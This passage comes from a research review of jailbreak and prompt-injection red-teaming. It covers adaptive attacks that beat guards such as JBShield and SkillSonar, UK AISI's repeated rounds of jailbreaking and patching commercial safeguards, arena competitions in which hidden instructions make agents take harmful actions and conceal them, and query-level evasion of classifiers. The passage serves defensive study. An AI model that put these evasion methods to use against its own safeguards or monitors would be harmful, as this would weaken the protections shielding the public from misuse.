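A defence can stop fixed attacks but fail against attacks fitted to it, as Nasr and colleagues found when they broke 12 defences. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found a similar gap in *STACK* (2025). On one set of harmful requests, an open pipeline of input and output guards cut the success rate of existing attacks to 0%, but an attack fitted to the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time.

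Those studies show that the defences were weak, but they don't measure how much a round of retraining helped. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Defense-as-Skill*, because they searched for attacks with and without their improved guard, using the same effort each time.

SkillSonar is a guard for AI agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. A malicious skill can lead an agent to leak passwords or damage files while it carries out an innocent task. SkillSonar is itself a skill, consisting of written instructions that tell the agent to check each sensitive action against the user's task, then go ahead, change the plan or ask for confirmation. Its developers improved it by running attacks, having a language model rewrite the instructions in response to the failures, and keeping the best version. The guards on a chatbot are classifiers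 rather than written instructions, but they go through much the same cycle of attack and repair.

The researchers sorted attacks into six families and kept two out of this process. They tested the finished guard on stored attacks, then reran the original attack loop against it. In this loop, one AI agent rewrites a malicious skill, another uses it, and a third judges whether the harm occurred and reports back to the first. The attacker had three rounds of revision both with and without the guard.

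| Attack family | Used to improve the guard? | Stored attacks: success without guard, then with it | Fresh attacks: success without guard, then with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data flow | No | 67.7%, 6.2% | 43.3%, 8.3% |
| Capability control | No | 59.4%, 14.5% | 55.0%, 26.7% |
| Specification integrity | Yes | 41.2%, 5.9% | 53.3%, 43.3% |
| Resources and reliability | Yes | 61.3%, 11.3% | 45.0%, 26.7% |
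| Execution safety | Yes | 48.6%, 5.7% | 33.3%, 10.0% |
| Operational side effects | Yes | 36.7%, 18.3% | 31.1%, 13.3% |

Overall, the guard cut the success rate of fresh attacks by about half, from 45.1% to 22.9%. It cut the success rate of stored attacks by about 80%, both for attack families used to improve the guard and for those left out. Relative reductions are the safer comparison because the stored collection contained only attacks that had already worked on an unguarded agent.

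The two most different results are surprising because the guard did better against privacy and data flow attacks, a family it had not been trained on, than against a family it had. It cut the success rate of new privacy and data flow attacks from 43.3% to 8.3%. It had been trained on specification integrity attacks, where a skill misrepresents what it does or what the job requires, but the success rate of new ones fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. The reported percentages are consistent with 60 attacks in that family, and with so few, a 10-point fall could easily be chance. The guard had seemed excellent on stored attacks from the same family.

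SkillSonar checks actions against the user's task, so attacks that make it unclear what the task involves may be especially hard for it to detect. If so, training it on more examples of these attacks might not help much. The comparison also shows that testing a guard on held-out attack families measures something different from testing it with new attacks. A developer who used only the held-out families would have missed the guard's worst weakness, which was in a family it had trained on.

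Fresh attacks did not always do better than stored ones. For operational side effects, the guard reduced attack success by 57% in the fresh test and by 50% in the stored one. Harder attacks also came from outside the attack loop. On SkillSafetyBench, a collection built by another team, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 93.3% to 52.9%.

A single search method can also miss many attacks that work. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their best guard with two methods, making 300 attempts with each. Both methods succeeded on the same 3, the weaker one alone succeeded on 6 more, and the stronger one alone succeeded on 55.

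### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

JBShield detects jailbreaks by reading a model's internal activations. It flags a prompt only if the activations show strong enough signals both that the request is harmful and that it is a jailbreak. Its developers had reported no successful attacks in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack specifically for JBShield that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations.

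The researchers then tried the easiest repair, recalibrating the detector with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt, and ran new attacks on every recalibrated version. The attacks succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time, and using more examples did not steadily lower that rate. The weakness was in the detector's rule itself, because an attacker who hides either signal gets past the detector wherever the thresholds are set.

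Derya and Sunar therefore designed a new detector. It measures how closely the model's activations line up with its "refusal direction", a pattern associated with refusing a request. It takes this measurement at three depths in the model and at the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives a list of 15 numbers, f. For harmless requests and for plainly harmful ones, the researchers calculate the average list, μ, and a matrix, Σ, that describes how the numbers usually vary together. The distance from a new prompt to either group is:

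d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which treats an unusual combination of values as far away even if each value is ordinary by itself. The detector flags a prompt if the smaller of the two distances is too large. A plainly harmful request usually passes the detector, which leaves the refusal to the model. Jailbreaks stand out because they resemble neither group, so the detector can be calibrated without examples of them.

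The new detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield when the detector's threshold was meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. With a threshold meant to flag 1%, it caught 81%. The researchers then tried two new attacks on the detector, with full knowledge of its design and settings. The better one succeeded on 7 of 100 requests (95% interval roughly 3% to 14%) and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

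The improvement plausibly comes from a conflict between the attacker's two goals. An attacker has to push the model's activations away from the pattern for harmless requests to make it answer, but has to match that pattern to escape the detector. The successful attacks took an average of 181 steps, while most others used nearly all of their 600, so searching for longer might not add many successes, but a different method might. Derya and Sunar tested only one model, Llama 3 8B, and leave open whether the detector would resist attackers who can directly manipulate the model's internal representation of a prompt.

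The rebuilt detector was also worse at catching some older attacks.

| Attack | JBShield detects | Rebuilt detector detects |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to JBShield | About 0% | 100% |
| In-the-wild jailbreak prompts | 91% | 96% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Five others | 97% to 100% | 100% |

An attacker facing JBShield would have chosen the fitted attack, which it almost never detected. Against the rebuilt detector, the attacker would do better with PAIR, an older method that produces natural-sounding prompts and escapes detection 42% of the time. In terms of detection alone, switching to PAIR would undo 42% of the rebuild's gain. JBShield had an advantage in this comparison because it uses separate settings for each attack family, which requires knowing the family of each attack. The rebuilt detector used the same settings for every attack.

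## Repeated rounds of attack and repair by the UK AI Security Institute

Laboratory researchers usually repair a guard only once. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, attacks commercial safeguards, reports its findings to the developer, and then attacks the repaired version. By December 2025 its red team had been doing this for two years and had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Its experts needed hours to break the best-protected systems, but only minutes for some others.

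### How a round works

Developers take part voluntarily. According to *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI does this work to inform governments about AI's risks and to help companies secure their systems. A developer typically gives the testers an early version of its safeguards, and they search for a universal jailbreak, which UK AISI defines as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to one model. The definition sets no minimum number of requests, so UK AISI's counts are not directly comparable with those from Anthropic's bounties.

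The developer then tries to fix the weakness, and the testers come back, free to invent new attacks each time.

The testers also have far more information than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave them access to unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models, according to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that testers could attack the others separately. Anthropic supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

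### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use software tools. As a precaution, the company treated it as capable of giving novices serious help with biological weapons. Its first safeguard was training the model to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier flagged anything related to biology and passed it to a reasoning model, which could block the answer. Automated systems and human reviewers also looked for accounts to ban.

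Government testers started on an older model, o3, with an earlier version of ChatGPT agent's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), they found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching, and all seven also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven but had not yet given the testers the updated system when it published the card, so the card contains no result for the fully patched safeguards.

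OpenAI doesn't say how many of the seven attacks were found in each round, which makes it hard to judge the patches. A falling count, such as four, two, one and then none, would suggest that the system was getting harder to break. It is also unclear how many of the attacks were variants of earlier ones.

OpenAI retested its reasoning monitor on difficult stored examples, some of them jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor caught 83.8% of the harmful examples, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. The set also included borderline cases, and OpenAI doesn't say how many of the harmful examples it missed were old jailbreaks.

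GPT-5 followed in August with the same monitoring models. In its system card, OpenAI says UK AISI found several ways past the model's refusals that didn't make its answers worse. The monitor flagged the harmful answers these produced, but one jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it when the card came out. OpenAI had already patched the seven earlier attacks, so this jailbreak was either new or an earlier one that worked again on the new model.

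The GPT-5 jailbreak looks like a second break after a round of patches, but the order of events is uncertain because UK AISI's testing of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent overlapped. OpenAI doesn't say when the testers found the jailbreak or whether the same prompts would have worked on ChatGPT agent. The two products shared monitors, so testing the prompts on ChatGPT agent would have helped show whether the weakness already existed in July.

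OpenAI dealt with more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI between May and August 2025, and the teams met about once a week. OpenAI trained some of its classifiers further and used the institute's universal jailbreaks to improve and measure its monitoring. Other reports led it to change how it enforced its policies or configured its products. Some configurations let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation, a problem that retraining the classifiers could not have fixed.

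OpenAI reports that UK AISI judged the full system to have become substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack and set off a large number of flags while developing it. This is the best evidence from the 2025 rounds that patching made attacks harder, but the judgement comes from the testers themselves, and neither organisation published how many hours each round took or how many flags it set off.

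### Anthropic's classifiers

UK AISI and its US counterpart tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In September 2025, Anthropic described five kinds of weakness.

| What the testers found | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|
| Prompt injections that got past the classifiers entirely | Patched them |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges | Redesigned the safeguards |
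| Requests disguised with ciphers and substituted characters | Improved its detection of disguised content |
| Universal jailbreaks that disguised both requests and answers | Made targeted changes to its filters |
| A universal jailbreak that an automated system had refined from a weaker one | Was still using it to improve the safeguards |

Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks any round involved or report any results from retests. It describes the automated refinement as recent but doesn't date the other findings, so readers can't reconstruct the rounds from its account.

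The missing dates matter because three of the five weaknesses involve disguised content. The testers may have tried a new disguise each time Anthropic blocked the last one, which would be displacement within an attack family. Or they may have found all three in the same early version, in which case the gaps existed from the start. Anthropic says its improved detection blocks disguised content "regardless of encoding method", but it reports no test on unfamiliar encodings.

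### From ten minutes to seven hours

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's red-teaming, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. His team of experts took about 10 minutes to break the safeguards of the earlier model and over seven hours to break those of the later one.

| What differed | Faster break | Slower break |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
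| Type of request, on one model | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Developer, among recent models | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, gives more detail on the first comparison. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and the two attacks got the models to answer at similar rates. The expert found and applied an already public attack on the first model, but the expert had to develop a new one for the second.

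The 40-fold increase therefore occurred because public attacks had stopped working and inventing a replacement took hours. The developer has to keep patching to preserve this gain, because if someone published the replacement and the developer didn't patch it, the next attacker might again need only ten minutes.

The comparison also isn't a before-and-after test of one patch. UK AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that they came from the same company. Developers differed widely at the time, so some of the increase could be due to a change of developer. The institute attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards at several companies, including safety training and real-time monitoring, and to more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

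Two single measurements also leave a lot of room for chance. Suppose an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of searching. If two models were equally hard to break, the chance that the second would take at least r times as long as the first would be:

1 / (1 + r)

For r = 40, this is about 2.4%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the true ratio is about 1 to 1,600. The assumption is crude because finding a known attack is a different task from inventing one, so the real uncertainty could be larger.

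#### Why the gap between subjects is not displacement

On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten minutes to get help with other harmful requests. Developers had added extra protection against a narrow set of biological requests. A monitoring model built for biology may not stop requests for help with fraud or harassment, which could leave the safeguards against those requests about as easy to bypass as before.

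Davies's figures don't include an earlier time for the other requests. If those also took ten minutes before the developer added the biological safeguards, the weakness already existed and remained afterward. A single team also chose which subjects to test, so the figures can't show that anyone gave up on biology and moved to something else.

Many attackers would have little reason to switch to a less protected subject. Someone who wants a biological weapon gains nothing from a jailbreak that produces abusive messages. Switching makes more sense for people who want to embarrass a company or win attention online. Davies suggests that the uneven protection explains why a model can look secure in its system card and still produce toxic posts on Twitter within days.

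UK AISI says the gap also exists because some subjects are easier to guard. If a type of request has few legitimate uses, a developer can block it strictly without annoying many customers. Coverage was uneven even within biological misuse, where models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not much harder to break. Using data from a public competition, UK AISI found that scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). This supports Davies's view that robustness came mainly from deliberate investment.

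### The 2026 results

The institute's 2026 tests of OpenAI's models focused on cybersecurity. In April, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.5 system card that UK AISI had developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the version it released blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate campaigns by other testers, but those attacks were already known. The most useful next step would have been for UK AISI to try new attacks on the repaired system, but nobody had published such a test.

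Six hours is far longer than the ten minutes Davies reported for non-biological requests on one model in 2025. OpenAI had built a separate monitoring system for cybersecurity by April 2026, so the difference fits his explanation that protection depends on investment. The comparison is loose, since the models differ and Davies didn't say which non-biological subjects his ten-minute figure covered.

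In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 with additional safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that read the model's internal activations and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks. The cyber safeguards on the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that these safeguards would also hinder some harmless users, who could retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model.

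According to the security company Penligent, the card reports that UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and developed some of them within hours. The attacks worked on long tasks and didn't seem to reduce the model's performance on public hacking tests. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

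On these figures, the institute's experts still needed hours to break a leading model's cyber safeguards in mid-2026. That is about as long as the hardest biological test took in 2025, but the two tests covered different subjects, so the figures don't show whether progress had stalled.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the resistance of four models in late July by how much it cost to reliably get their help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the attacks. The GPT-5.6 result is consistent with UK AISI's, because the institute attacked versions from before the launch and OpenAI then fixed the attacks the institute reported. The comparison suggests that the gap between developers remained wide.

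### What the hours leave out

Davies calls time to a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". Each published figure records how long one expert team took, and other teams can get very different results. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI hired 19 people with biology doctorates to attack it. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Only three contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for making weapons, and its monitor would have blocked all three. FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the same model and found a possible way past the monitoring, but the method made the answers much worse. UK AISI got past every layer without that loss of quality, but it had inside information that would have made the search easier.

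An ordinary attacker may therefore take longer to succeed than UK AISI did. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on the more resistant model.

Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. With only its earlier skills, the team might have needed more than seven hours to break the second model, so the increase in time may understate how much the safeguards improved. A tester who has spent months with a company's policies and monitoring models may also find the next weakness quickly, even if the patches are good.

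Bans are a larger difference between testers and real attackers. OpenAI disabled bans for UK AISI's accounts, so the institute could keep searching after repeated flags. While OpenAI's red-teamers were testing ChatGPT agent, the company ran two days of their traffic through its enforcement process to check that process. The system sent every active tester's account for human review, and the reviewers banned all of those accounts. A real attacker would have had to start again with new accounts, perhaps many times, and the published hours don't include that work.

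Exempt accounts and inside information make systems look easier to break than they are for outsiders, but using a ready-made attack on the first model makes the later improvement look larger. A more useful record would give the flags, queries and accounts for each round alongside the hours.

### Monitoring across queries

The number of flags became central to UK AISI's advice in February 2026. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported an automated attack that got past deployed classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and about 800,000 against OpenAI's, and it repeatedly triggered flags. UK AISI says those flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned. Its announcement doesn't name the version of Anthropic's classifiers, so it is unclear how the newer system,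 which combines a probe and a guard, would have done.

UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone will stop this kind of attack. A guard that checks each exchange separately can block an attacker thousands of times and still leave them free to try again. The institute therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries, since the failed attempts can reveal an attacker who may eventually find a prompt that the guard misses.

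Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker needs 660,000 queries and a quarter of them trigger a flag. If the developer bans each account at its 50th flag, the attacker will use up 3,300 accounts. If each account takes ten minutes to set up, that adds 550 hours of work, although the classifier itself is no harder to fool.

The benefit depends on linking accounts that belong to the same person. Otherwise, an attacker could stay below the limit on each account by spreading the search across enough of them. Businesses that build products on a developer's model pose a similar problem, since thousands of customers may share one account. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an optional identifier that businesses can use to distinguish their users, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

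Monitoring is also better at catching the search for a jailbreak than the first use of a finished one, because someone who gets a working prompt from a friend makes no failed attempts to detect. Repeated use might still reveal a pattern, but a person who needs only a few answers could finish before anyone notices. Strict limits also hinder legitimate users. Security researchers ask many questions that resemble an attacker's, and OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is a coarse measure in their field.

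Both companies developed specific defences against the February attack, and UK AISI continued testing them. By July, OpenAI was also using automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. To test such a system fairly, UK AISI would need accounts that the developer can ban, and would have to count the time spent replacing banned ones.

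## Public red-teaming arenas and retests of old jailbreaks

UK AISI's own tests rely on a few experts with inside information. The institute also helps run public competitions in which hundreds or thousands of people attack many models at once. These competitions produce far more data on what attackers try, but they compare different models, not one model before and after a patch. Bug bounty companies also rerun old jailbreaks on new models. These reruns can reveal weaknesses that a developer has left open, but they can't show what attackers will try next.

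### How an arena works

Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, opened its public Arena in September 2024. For each competition it sets a list of target behaviours, such as getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Participants pick a behaviour and a model, then try to elicit that behaviour from the model in a simulated setting. They don't know whose model they are attacking. Automated judges decide whether an attack worked, and participants win money for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first.

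*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a March and April 2025 competition sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. Participants attacked AI agents either directly in conversation or by indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a log file. Human experts at UK AISI and its US counterpart settled appeals against the automated judges' decisions.

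*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor that used only indirect attacks. An attack had to trigger a harmful action and keep the user from noticing. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model scored how well the agent's final message hid what had happened.

| | Agent competition, 2025 | Indirect injection, published 2026 |
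|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The two overall success rates are close, but the later attacks also had to stay hidden and targeted different models. The rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Zou and colleagues give an average of 12.7% per user session for 2025, probably because one session could contain several attempts. In the later competition, participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded.

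Every model in both competitions failed at least once. In the later one, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main rounds, participants got Gemini to carry out all 37 behaviours and Opus to carry out 13. In the earlier competition, held in 2025, attacks succeeded least often against Claude models, but participants still made every model fail on every behaviour. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%.

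These rates don't estimate how often real attacks succeed. In the later competition, participants could read the agent's conversation before writing an attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to find out or guess both.

Gray Swan ran further rounds of the prompt injection contest up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and a broader challenge that November. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists attack success rates for 24 models in the November challenge, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range is about as wide as before, but the tasks and models had changed, so we can't tell from these figures whether safeguards improved.

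Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A falling success rate could therefore partly reflect a weaker pool of attackers.

### What changed between rounds

Neither paper compares a model before and after a patch. The earlier competition, in 2025, added new behaviours and agent capabilities in weekly waves. The later one also added behaviours in waves, and it added GPT-5.1 for the last wave.

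Developers could still use the results to patch their models, since Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks on its own models. Dziemian and colleagues planned a new competition every quarter, each with new scenarios and the latest models. If Anthropic trained on one round's attacks and did better in the next, the improvement could therefore come from the patch, the new model or easier tasks.

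Attack methods can also change when nobody patches anything. For most of the later competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. For a few models, successful attacks began to rise faster partway through, possibly because participants had found a strong method and reused it. In one case, one person succeeded with 63 nearly identical attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. If a developer had released a patch just before that method spread, the change could easily have looked like displacement.

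A model's entry date can also affect its results. Zou and colleagues warn that OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, which may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it because participants had already had time to develop attacks on the other models. A patched model that entered partway through would have the same disadvantage.

### Transfer between models

Arenas are much better at measuring transfer, or whether an attack that beat one model also beats another. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the transfer rate in the 2025 competition at 15% to 50%. Dziemian and colleagues measured it by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 competition models and two others. They found that attacks that had beaten the strongest models usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare.

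| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that the most widely transferable attacks may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the pattern too. Only 44 of the rerun attacks had beaten Opus, and they came from the minority of behaviours on which anyone had beaten it. Those behaviours may have been easier to elicit from every model. Participants also adapted successful attacks from one model to another, which Dziemian and colleagues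 say may have inflated the transfer rates.

If Anthropic patched Opus against one of those 44 attacks, an attacker could often switch to another company's model and use the same text with little extra effort. But attackers can't simply develop an attack on a weak model and reuse it on a well-protected one. They have to search on the protected model itself, where the developer may notice their failed attempts.

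A developer can't use transfer rates to judge whether its own patch will hold. Two companies' models differ in training, safeguards and much else, while a patched guard may differ from the old one only in having been trained on a particular attack. That training may stop an attack that still works on five other models, but an attacker might then get through by changing a few words.

In the transfer tests, many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so up to half could fail without any patch. If every attack in a collection had a 60% chance of working each time, a developer who reran 100 of them once after a useless patch would see about 40 fail and might conclude that the patch had stopped them. With three tries each, about 94 would work at least once (1 − 0.4^3 = 0.936). Testers should therefore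 repeat each attack several times on both the old and new versions.

The comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, comes closest to a before-and-after test. The stored attacks succeeded 45% of the time on the older model and 16% on the newer one. The collection favoured the newer model because it included up to 369 attacks, nine for each of 41 scenarios, chosen for having beaten the older one. But even if all 369 had worked again on the older model, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded about 36% of the time on it and at most 19% on the newer one. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly better at resisting these attacks. However, Google had changed the whole model, and nobody in this test was searching for new ways to beat it.

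### Capability and robustness

More capable models were only slightly harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond and found a correlation of −0.31, where −1 would mean that attack success fell in a straight line as capability rose. GPQA Diamond scores therefore accounted for about 10% of the variation in attack success between models, much as UK AISI reported. With 13 models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong link or with none.

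Comparisons of individual models make a strong link between capability and robustness look less likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Zou and colleagues also found in 2025 that o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. Within the Claude family, larger models did better, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. All three came from the same developer, so their safety training was probably similar.

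If Davies is right that robustness comes mainly from targeted investment, a developer can't count on an unpatched weakness disappearing in its next model.

### 0DIN's retest of Claude Fable 5

Mozilla's bug bounty program, 0DIN, pays researchers for new jailbreaks, turns each one into an automated test, and runs the collection on new models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks from this collection worked on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, shortly after its release. The same collection had produced 91 successes on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7.

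Hall doesn't say how many jailbreaks 0DIN tried. 0DIN's *claude-fable-5* page lists 5,049 probes over three scans, of which 33 (0.65%) succeeded. If the scans were identical in size and result, each had 1,683 probes and 11 successes, which is the number of successes Hall reports.

The number of probes matters because 0DIN's collection has grown. Figueroa (2025), in *0DIN's Real-World Jailbreak Benchmark*, counted 38 successful jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 when the collection had just over 450 probes, or about 8%. The 130 successes on Opus 4.7 would be a similar rate, 8% to 9%, if its scan was the size of those in 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* from mid-2026, which used between 1,385 and 1,697 probes. On the same assumption, Opus 4.8 failed 5% to 7% of its probes. Fable 5's rate was therefore at least eight times lower than that of Opus 4.8, a large improvement against known attacks.

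It is also unclear what counted as a success. In 2025, 0DIN paid a bounty if a jailbreak scored at least 70% in testing on any model in the program, but Figueroa doesn't say whether the automated scanner used the same pass mark. Hall doesn't say whether the 11 drew out detailed, accurate instructions or only something the model should have refused.

Hall also does not name the topics of the 11 jailbreaks, so they may not have involved Fable 5's strongest safeguards, which SecurityWeek reported cover high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology. A jailbreak that produced abusive text, for example, would not show whether those safeguards can be bypassed.

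Another result suggests that 0DIN's collection mostly measures something other than safeguards on high-risk subjects. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 failed 617 of 0DIN's 1,697 probes, or 36%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 both held up in its tests that month, which covered only chemical, biological and cyber attacks. 0DIN may have scanned a different version of GPT-5.6, but the contrast fits Davies's description of protection that varies by subject. Anthropic expected narrow jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said that it aimed to make universal ones very expensive to produce.

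0DIN has a commercial interest in these results. It charges for full access to its jailbreak collection and advertises scans that it says will rerun whenever a customer changes models. In the article, Hall invites readers to request a trial. Customers have more reason to pay for repeated scans if old jailbreaks keep working. Hall stresses that 11 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model, but this may overstate how much was left to test. If the June run covered 1,683 probes, it used nearly the whole collection, so any large increase would have to come from new attacks. Hall does give Anthropic credit for the low number.

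The retest is good evidence that Fable 5 launched with some known weaknesses still open. We can call them residual gaps only if the same jailbreaks had worked on earlier Claude models, which we can't assume because 0DIN accepts a jailbreak that works on any model in its program. Hall gives only totals, so the 11 may not all be among the 91 that beat Opus 4.8. Even if they are, they would show incomplete patching, not displacement. A scanner runs through a fixed list, so evidence of displacement has to come from people who can choose what to try next.

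### What arenas would have to publish

An arena could settle the question by publishing a record of every attempt, including failures. Each entry would need the time, an anonymous code for the participant, the attack family, the exact versions of the model and guards, and the result. The developer would need to add the date of each patch and the attack family it was meant to stop.

The arena should also keep an unpatched copy of the target running alongside the patched one, because participants learn and share methods whether or not anyone releases a patch. The effect of the patch on attackers' choices is then:

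Shift caused by the patch = (share after − share before, patched copy) − (share after − share before, unpatched copy)

An attack family's "share" is the percentage of attempts that use it. As an invented example, suppose a developer patches one copy of a model against role-play attacks and leaves another copy unpatched. Encoding attacks then rise from 20% to 50% of attempts on the patched copy, and from 20% to 30% on the unpatched one. The patch caused 20 percentage points of the 30-point rise, and the other 10 would have happened anyway.

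If 4% of encoding attempts succeed throughout, the guard is no weaker against encoding than before. But for every 1,000 attempts of all kinds, successful encoding attacks rise from 8 to 20 on the patched copy and from 8 to 12 on the unpatched copy, so displacement accounts for eight of the patched copy's 12 additional successes. If the encoding success rate on the patched copy rose to 8%, the patch might have weakened the guard, or participants might have improved with practice. Rerunning the new attacks on the unpatched copy would help distinguish between these explanations.

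The arena would have to assign each participant to one copy at random and keep them there. Otherwise, someone could develop an attack on one copy and use it on the other, and the comparison would no longer isolate the patch's effect.

Gray Swan already collects much of this data. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort attempts into 27 strategies, and they plotted successes in the order that attempts occurred. Each attempt received about four labels, but a study of displacement would need one main family for each attempt. Few attacks on robust models succeed, too. Only about 60 of 12,000 attempts on Opus did, so changes in what attackers try would be easier to measure than changes in how often each method works.

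Gray Swan could publish only the times, labels and results of the attacks, which would be enough for this analysis, and continue to withhold most of the text. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) released more than this, publishing a dataset from a challenge in which participants attacked an email assistant protected by several defences. UK AISI and CAISI already receive the full data from Gray Swan's later competition, so they could do the analysis privately if developers gave them the patch dates and agreed to leave an unpatched copy running.

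## Claude Fable 5 and its revised safeguards, June to November 2026

Arenas rarely record when a developer patched a model, but the dates are public for Claude Fable 5. Between June and November 2026, outsiders bypassed its safeguards, and Anthropic patched them while a US government order kept the model offline. Anthropic then loosened them twice. The patch blocks nearly every use of the technique it was trained on. There is much less evidence about other attacks, and most of it comes from tests of a later model, Fable 5.1.

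### Launch and withdrawal

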